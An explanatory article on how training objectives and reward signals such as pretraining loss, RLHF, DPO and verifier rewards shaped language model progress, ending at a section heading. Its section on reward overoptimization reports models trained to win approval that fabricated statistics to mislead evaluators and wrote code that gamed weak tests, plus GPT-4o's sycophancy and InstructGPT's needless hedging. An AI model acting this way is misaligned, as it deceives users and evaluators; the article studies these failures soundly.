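# Training objectives and reward signals as drivers of language model progress

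## What are training objectives and reward signals?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. The developer chooses a quantity for training to raise or lower, called the training objective. In the first and longest-established stage of training, the objective measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Later stages often use a reward signal instead, which is a score for something the model wrote. Reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods, tries to raise this score. The score might come from a model that predicts what human judges like, a program that checks answers against a key, or a second language model that grades the text.

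Since 2020, developers have changed the training objective several times, and new abilities followed each change: following instructions, then long mathematical reasoning, then hours of independent work on software. This order suggests that the new objectives led to the abilities, but doesn't establish it. Any reported gain in test scores can mean that the model solves problems it could not solve before, that an ordinary request now brings out an ability it already had, or that the score no longer measures the same thing, for example because test questions leaked into the training data.

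### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are chunks of text that can be a whole word, a piece of one, or a single character. Each model has a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3 had about 50,000 tokens, and *gpt oss*, OpenAI's documentation for a family of openly downloadable models, lists 201,088.

Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The sky is", a good model puts a lot of probability on "blue" and very little on "serendipity". To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

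Pretraining, the first stage, runs the model over trillions of tokens of existing text and compares each prediction with the token that really came next. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, gives the standard loss, which in its averaged form is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the true token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Suppose the model gave the true token a probability of 0.25. The loss for that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms (the same quantity is exactly 2 bits). Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, here 4. The model was as uncertain as if it had four equally likely tokens to choose from. A probability of 1 costs nothing, while 0.001%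 for "blue" costs about 11.5 nats. Training works out which way to nudge each parameter so that the true token becomes a little likelier, takes a small step, and moves on to more text. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers.

Developers closely track the pretraining loss, which is the average loss on text that the model has not seen. Lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in November 2026, reports that the logarithm of perplexity on the company's own code is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, or a perplexity of roughly 2.7 and 2.5. The gap is small, yet GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation and GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing. Nobody expects the loss to reach zero, because some text is unpredictable. In *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh gives the example of a sentence that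 begins "Bob's favorite color is", whose ending depends on Bob. The loss also depends on the tokenizer and the choice of text, as the blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so comparisons between companies are unreliable.

Pachocki concedes a bigger gap in perplexity as a measure of capability. Models can get much better at hard problems by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this doesn't change their perplexity or pretraining loss. The early way to get a chain of thought was to add "Let's think step by step" to the request.

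### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced "George W. Bush", then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, and the international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training a Llama 3.1 base model further, replied to the same words with two sentences saying that Bush was president and giving his dates in office. On this question, at least, the base model already had the knowledge, and the extra training made the answer more usable.

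All training after pretraining is called post-training. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by stronger models, and train on them with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. They leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict what users will ask. They also take smaller steps. For OLMo 2, an open model, the peak step size in SFT was a thirtieth of the one in pretraining, to avoid damaging what the model had already learned.

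SFT is limited because it requires good answers to already exist. Its loss gives every token in those answers equal weight, whether the token is part of the decisive step of a proof or a filler word. It also doesn't show the model what a bad answer looks like.

### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring outputs sampled from it and making high-scoring ones more likely, without giving it an example answer to imitate. The model is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. For a language model, an action is usually a complete output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a model trained to predict human comparisons of outputs. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses an automatic check, called a verifier, such as an answer key or a program's tests.

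The basic update is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ with reward $R(y)$, it moves the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[(R(y)-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over outputs the policy produces. In the textbook's chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert splits the expression into two parts. The sum of gradients is the direction that makes a given output more likely. The factor in front measures how good that output was compared with a baseline $b$, which is often the average reward.

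If a model tries a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward gives every token in the correct attempt a weight of +0.75, which makes it more likely, and every token in the failed attempts a weight of −0.25, which makes it less likely. Because the score applies to the whole output, training also makes sound steps in a failed attempt less likely and mistakes in the correct one more likely. Training needs many samples to favor the steps that help.

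The formula comes from differentiating the average reward, which is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability times its reward. An output's reward doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so only the probabilities change, and the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the average reward is therefore an average too, which a developer can estimate from a few samples instead of summing over all possible texts. The scorer also doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be anything, including a test suite or a person.

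If the baseline is zero, every reward is 1, and the outputs come from a file of chosen answers, the policy-gradient formula becomes the gradient of the SFT loss with its sign reversed. Reinforcement learning therefore differs from SFT in that the model learns from its own outputs and the only feedback on each one is a score for the whole output.

A toy case shows how that can be enough. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small language-model networks to compute the parity of 50 bits, that is, whether the product of fifty values of +1 or −1 is positive or negative. Three quarters of the training examples gave only the answer. The rest wrote out the running product bit by bit, a miniature chain of thought. After some ten million examples of next-token prediction, the model's most likely output was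 still a bare guess, right half the time. When training switched to rewarding correct final answers, accuracy reached 100% after only a handful of further sequences, and outputs grew from one token to fifty.

At the end of pretraining, the model wrote long worked solutions in 25% of its samples, all of them correct. The rest were right half the time, so 62.5% of all samples were correct, and 40% of the correct ones were worked solutions. Training only on the rewarded samples therefore raises the share of worked solutions from 25% to 40% in one round, and the share keeps climbing in later rounds, even though the reward doesn't depend on length or method. The setup assumes that the pretraining data already contains correct worked solutions, which the researchers consider a natural way to think of the internet, even for the hardest tasks.

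### How much information each signal carries

Pretraining shows the model the correct next token at every step, while reinforcement learning on outcomes may give it a single pass or fail after thousands of tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord quantified the difference in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model that has learned nothing can gain at most about 16 bits from each token, the information needed to pick one token out of 100,000. The gain falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to nearer 3 once pretraining is well under way.

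For reinforcement learning, Ord based his estimate on the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a hard school mathematics competition. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so training on outputs of that length yields less than 0.0001 bits per token. Tasks that take a person an hour or two may need a million tokens of output, in which case pretraining yields roughly a million times as many bits per token.

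Dwarkesh notes that a pass or fail is informative only to the extent that the result was in doubt. It carries at most one bit, at a pass rate of 50%, and only about 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1%, because failure was nearly certain. A newly initialized model that tried to learn "The sky is blue" from rewards would have to propose perhaps 100,000 wrong words before it found the right one. This is why reinforcement learning on language models starts from a model that already succeeds some of the time, and why developers often add data resembling the target tasks late in pretraining to raise the starting success rate.

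The total information supplied by rewards over a training run is small. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of efficient fine-tuning methods, counts 320,000 bits for a complete run on a standard set of mathematics problems (10,000 problems, 32 attempts each). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that skipped SFT, went through 5.3 million attempts, which at one bit each is less than a megabyte.

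Reinforcement learning nevertheless works quickly. Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, reports strong gains after as few as ten training steps and offers an explanation that he labels speculative. He suggests that most of the information in pretraining is noise for any one task, because predicting a word in the middle of a solution rarely decides whether the solution is right. A reward carries far less information, but all of it is about success at the task. His best evidence is that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful outputs, which provides the dense signal with much the same data, does worse than reinforcement learning, though he gives no figures.

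*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when training can adjust only a handful of numbers. The model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was frozen, and the trained numbers fed into its layers through fixed random matrices. With 13 numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, from 76% to 91%, while SFT reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and SFT 84%. These results fit the idea that imitation wastes capacity on irrelevant detail, but the SFT runs copied the dataset's answers, and training on text the model wrote itself might have given different results.

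The size of the gain is also somewhat doubtful. In a second set of runs in the same paper, which followed another group's training setup, the untrained 7B model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised this to 91.8%. The untrained model's score was twelve points higher than in the first set of runs. That difference seems to come from the prompt or answer format, which may also account for part of the headline gain. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. In the second set of runs, the score on problems from the 2023 AMC, an American mathematics competition, rose from 30.0% to 54.5%.

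Ord warned that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit about success is more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty forum comment. He guessed that because the signal contains so little information, models would become highly skilled in the areas developers train on but gain fewer of the unexpected abilities that emerged from pretraining. Beren reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks neither method generalizes very far, and that pretraining only seems to because predicting the next token across the whole internet already involves an enormous number of tasks.

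### How the recipes changed

Developers apply these objectives in sequence. The dates below for the main published recipes come from Lambert's November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, and the quantities come from his textbook.

| Year | Recipe | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | SFT on about 10,000 examples; a reward model built from human comparisons; reinforcement learning against that reward model |
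| 2024 | Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | SFT on about 1 million examples, mostly synthetic; about 1 million preference pairs; RLVR on about 10,000 prompts |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | SFT on over 100,000 reasoning samples; large-scale RLVR; SFT on about 800,000 filtered outputs; a last round of reinforcement learning with mixed rewards |
| 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | Shared SFT; specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning; a merger of the specialists into one model |

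The Tülu 3 team coined the term RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) but used the method only as a small final training step. A few months later DeepSeek made it central to training R1, although the reinforcement learning still took only about 5% as much computing time as pretraining the base model. In 2026, developers merged specialist models into one through on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match its teachers' token probabilities on text the student generated. The Chinese company Moonshot merged nine specialists this way for Kimi K3, and DeepSeek merged more than ten for V4.

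Not all labs have settled on this design, and some run several rounds of reinforcement learning before the merger. The companies with the strongest models don't publish their full recipes, so the table lists the date each method became public. Some labs may well have used these methods earlier.

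## What did training on human preferences add?

For many requests, writing the good answer that SFT needs is hard, but choosing between two answers is fairly easy. Most people would struggle to write a good short story about a bear at the beach, but they can read two and say which they prefer. RLHF turns these choices into a reward signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that the field went on to follow. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

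### From comparisons to a reward model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. They wrote example answers for SFT, then ranked the models' answers, four to nine for each prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so labelers produce comparisons much faster this way than by judging one pair at a time.

The comparisons go into training a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for rating competitors from the results of their matches, connects those numbers to the labelers' choices. If two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a labeler prefers the first is

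$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores the first answer 1.2 and the second 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the first is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. If the labeler picked the first answer, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler picked the second, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the first score down and the second up.

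Only the difference between scores matters. A one-point gap predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scored answer, whether the scores are 1.2 and 0.2 or 101.2 and 100.2, so OpenAI shifted the scale to make the labelers' example answers average zero. A reward of 1.2 means only that people would probably choose the answer over one with a lower score. It doesn't show that the answer is right, because labelers can rank two false answers as easily as two true ones.

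The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. To test whether the reward model had only learned the preferences of particular labelers, Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out and 72.4% on the groups used for training. These accuracies are close to the rates of agreement between labelers, so a reward model probably could not have learned much more from these labels.

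### Raising the reward without drifting too far

The last step is reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the score. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a descendant of REINFORCE that limits how far a single update can move the model. The quantity that PPO raises is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

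where $\pi_\phi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The second term is a penalty for drift. If training has made an answer 20 times likelier than it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3, and with β set to 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points of reward. Averaged over the model's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two models are identical.

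The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and most of OpenAI's comparisons covered answers written by the SFT models. On very different text, its scores are extrapolations, and reinforcement learning readily finds outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper. For a given reward, the best possible policy is

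$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the two answers with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, and suppose that the starting model was equally likely to write either. With β at 0.5, the ideal policy writes the first answer $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as often as the second. With β at 0.1 the ratio is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the second answer practically disappears. So β sets how seriously the model takes a small difference in score.

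### Removing the reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, usually called DPO, that starts from this exact solution. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes through the steps. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

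$Z(x)$ would be hopeless to compute, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of the labeler's choice that contains nothing except the language model's own probabilities:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

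Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The language model serves as its own reward model. In the running example, if the two answers start out equally likely and the model comes to favor the first by a factor of 7.4, the implied score difference is 0.5 × ln 7.4, or about 1. The predicted probability that the labeler prefers the first answer is again 73%.

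Training then resembles SFT. A program computes the probabilities of the two stored answers under the current model and under a frozen copy of the starting model, then takes a gradient step to make the labeler's choice more probable. It doesn't generate new text or need a separate reward model. In the original experiments, DPO matched or beat the PPO-based methods with almost no tuning, which made preference training practical for groups much smaller than OpenAI. The basic method learns from a fixed set of pairs, however, so nobody judges the new kinds of answers that the model starts to write as it changes.

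### What InstructGPT gained and lost

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all starting from GPT-3. Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

A better prompt closes some of that gap. GPT-3 does better when the request follows a few examples of an assistant being helpful, and two researchers competed for an hour each to find the best such prefix. InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71% against GPT-3 with the winning prefix. Labelers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with the prefix, the SFT model, and the model trained with reinforcement learning.

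Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger, but they were judging whether an answer did what the prompt asked, not how much the model knew. GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task. When asked what a list called C was for in a short piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options instead of an answer. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 answered this question properly about half the time, so it had the ability, but plain requests drew it out unreliably. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3, which also suggests that it changed the model's behavior more than it added knowledge.

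The tuned models also made things up less often. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The tuned models followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, though both were rare in the fine-tuning data. But they also hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT said the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect this happened because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility, so the reward model learned to score hedging highly.

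Scores on several academic benchmarks went down. Reinforcement learning alone made the models worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP tests), at choosing sensible endings for short passages (HellaSwag), and at translating French into English. OpenAI's fix was to keep pretraining a little during reinforcement learning, by adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary text:

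$$+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining data}}\left[\log\pi_\phi(x)\right]$$

This reduced the performance losses on all the benchmarks and left labelers' preferences about the same. The model scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag but somewhat below it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. A stronger KL penalty worked less well because it lowered reward a lot and never fully restored performance on SQuAD and DROP.

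Academic benchmarks in 2022 also failed to measure most of what RLHF did, because they were a poor guide to what customers wanted. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Classification and question answering, which dominate such collections, made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

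### Preference training and capability scores

Later work found that preference training can also raise test scores. NVIDIA built *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a family of open models, from Meta's Llama 3 and trained the models to reason at length. Near the end of training, after SFT on reasoning examples, NVIDIA gave the 49-billion-parameter model two rounds of preference training against a reward model. The prompts were general ones for a helpful assistant and did not target mathematics, coding or science.

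The score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests that a language model grades, rose from 69.1 to 88.1. This gain alone would mean little, because training on preferences should raise scores on a test that measures preference. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) asked whether the preferences of language-model judges track progress on more concrete measures, and their title, *Style Outweighs Substance*, is a fair warning that they may not. But NVIDIA's researchers also saw gains on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, programming and every other benchmark they used except IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as word limits.

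They guess that preference training helps the model make better use of knowledge and skills it already has. This would fit the GPT-3 example, though they didn't test it. The size of the effect is also hard to measure, because they published scores only for the model after SFT and for the finished model, which also went through a separate run on instruction following. Between those two points, accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 93.2% to 96.6% with long reasoning switched on, but fell from 76.8% to 74.0% with it switched off. Improving conversational quality also tended to lower instruction following, and the reverse, so the team merged several versions of the model to find a compromise.

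### Is it all on the surface?

*LIMA* (2023) gave the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" to the idea that post-training only brings out what is already there. The hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, meaning the training that makes a model into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples in a consistent style should be enough. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on only 1,000 prompts and answers, some from online question-and-answer forums and some that they wrote themselves.

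Getting a good assistant from 1,000 examples suggests that a full training recipe is partly superficial, but it doesn't show how much. Chen, Perin and colleagues tried to measure the share in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025). They trained the output layer of Meta's Llama 2 base model to imitate the next-token probabilities of the chat version, and kept all the earlier layers frozen. The output layer turns the network's final internal state into a probability for each token, so the training could change which words the model chose but not how it processed the question.

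The 7-billion-parameter base model complied with harmful requests 66% of the time. With a new output layer, that rate fell to zero, matching the chat model. The new layer recovered less of the chat model's gain on other tests. On the GSM8K math problems, the base model scored 3.7% alone and 14.0% with the new layer, while the chat model scored 23.0%. On TruthfulQA, a test that invites common misconceptions, the 7-billion model recovered nearly all of the gain and the 13-billion model about two thirds.

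In one problem, a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and gave $203. With a new output layer, it began "To find the total cost", worked out each product correctly, and then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model wrote much the same solution and got the right total, $694. Much of the benefit came from the first few words of the answer, which led the model to work step by step, but a new output layer wasn't enough to get the addition right.

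How much this settles depends on whether "superficial" should mean "in the output layer". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason for it to. They propose to measure information instead. The complexity of a task $T$ at a performance level $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level when it can use the model:

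$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a set of small changes to the parameters, all of which count toward its length in bits. The hypothesis is then that short programs are enough to make pretrained models good at many hard tasks. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so every measured length is an upper limit on it.

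The programs were very short. On GSM8K, base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on their own. A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, an open model, to 72.2%. One of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a single photograph, raised it to 78.4%. These sizes don't reflect the work of finding the programs, which can take a lot of data and computation.

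Lambert, whose textbook treats RLHF as a central part of modern training, objects to the hypothesis. He writes that many papers after ChatGPT offered cheap substitutes for RLHF based on a small amount of SFT, but that later research repeatedly showed strong models can't easily do without RLHF. If the ability were already present, a few examples should be enough to bring a model to its best performance, and they usually aren't.

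Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that their definition includes the performance level because a short program can get most of the way while the last part takes a long one. They couldn't get Olmo 3 much past 78.4% even with their longest programs. Their results also give Lambert's side some support. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best GSM8K score they could reach from the pretrained version was 58.4%, with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. From the post-trained version they reached 82.8%, and programs longer than 10,000 bits hardly helped. So post-training made good performance much easier to reach and also raised the best score they could reach. Part of that rise may come from the post-training data, which included GSM8K's training problems.

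The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. Both accept that a little information greatly improves a pretrained model, and that a full post-training recipe improves it further. Because these recipes combine SFT, preference training and other stages, none of the results isolates what human preferences contributed. Whether reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers creates new abilities is a separate dispute.

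### When approval replaces ability

A reward model approximates human judgment, and a language model trained against it for long enough will exploit its errors. Measuring this with human raters would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers labeled by the gold model, then optimized a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

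The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ is three times $b$, to take an arbitrary case, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 55 nats, and by about 400 nats all of the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues found that the constants change smoothly with the size of the reward model. They found no such clean rule for the number of human comparisons, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, although this is the number a developer pays for.

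DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found the same rise and fall for DPO and its relatives. The formula above fit well, but so did a simple quadratic curve in $d$, so the shape is better established than the exact law. Smaller models were more prone to rely on simple features such as length. Correcting the objective for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

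Both studies used a model as the judge, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used people. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write code that passed a full set of tests. The reading reward came from a reward model trained either on judgments of this same task or on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The researchers had seen that people mostly check code with a couple of easy tests, so the programming reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

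Evaluators then judged answers the model gave before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
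| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the reading task with a task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing at random. The trained models made up authoritative-sounding statistics and argued consistently, whereas the untrained ones would start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained models' programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on writing a few tests, which incorrect programs often passed.

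To check whether the reinforcement learning itself was at fault, Wen and colleagues ran the same training with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers. Correctness improved, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flaw was in the reward signal. It's unclear how far this extends to other settings, since the models were small and the evaluators were rushed. But members of the public who rate answers for companies usually spend even less time.

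OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and agreed with nearly everything. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article about the episode, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations, and received lines celebrating hunger.

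Within days OpenAI restored the previous version. Its April 29 notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn update "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it said that this time it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is the company's own diagnosis of one release, not the result of an experiment, and OpenAI had made several adjustments to the model's personality at once. Still, users can give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer as easily as to a useful one. In a longer account a few days later, OpenAI concluded that it should test for personality problems in the same way as for other safety risks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025).

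### Leaderboards built on preference

Human preferences are also used to measure models. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, but it scores each model rather than each answer. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time. Because the requests come from the public and keep changing, there is no fixed list of test questions to memorize.

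The votes mix substance with style. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's operators asked why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high while Claude ranked lower than people's experience with it would suggest. They added each answer's length and formatting to the statistical model to separate voters' preference for long, heavily formatted answers from their preference for a particular chatbot, and the ranking changed. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone after noticing that newer models on the site had become more expressive. Such corrections can also discount real quality, since a well-organized answer can be a better answer.

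A harder problem arises when companies aim for the leaderboard score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

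To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. That gap is ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, but a company that can pick its best result benefits from the noise. With these margins, the best of 27 identical models would land about 20 points above its true score. Real differences between versions add to this advantage. Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The size of the total advantage is unclear because the paper describes its simulation in two incompatible ways, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and of about 50 points from 20.

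Taking part in Arena also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all requests on the site, while 83 models with downloadable parameters shared about 30%. To test the effect of this data, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times with the same amount of training, varying only the share of data that came from Arena. The model's win rate on Arena Hard against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, changed little, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

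The gain can still be real, since a model that practices on real requests may well answer them better. Arena's operators made a similar point in reply. The Decoder quotes them as saying that the rankings "reflect millions of fresh, real human preferences" and that it is a good thing if testing before release helps companies satisfy those preferences. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they add that any developer may test several versions, and that the bias from picking a winner disappears quickly as new votes come in. Fresh votes do remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, because they pull a lucky model's score back down. They don't correct for a company choosing a version that pleases voters more without being more capable.

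Meta's Llama 4 was such a case. In April 2025, Meta entered an "Experimental" version that Arena's operators described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reposted by Willison, 2025). Meta released a different model to the public, and the operators said it should have made this clearer. They added the public version to the site and tightened their rules. Arena's current policy, updated in April 2026, requires a developer to confirm in writing that the model it tests early is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

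## What did training on automatically checked answers add?

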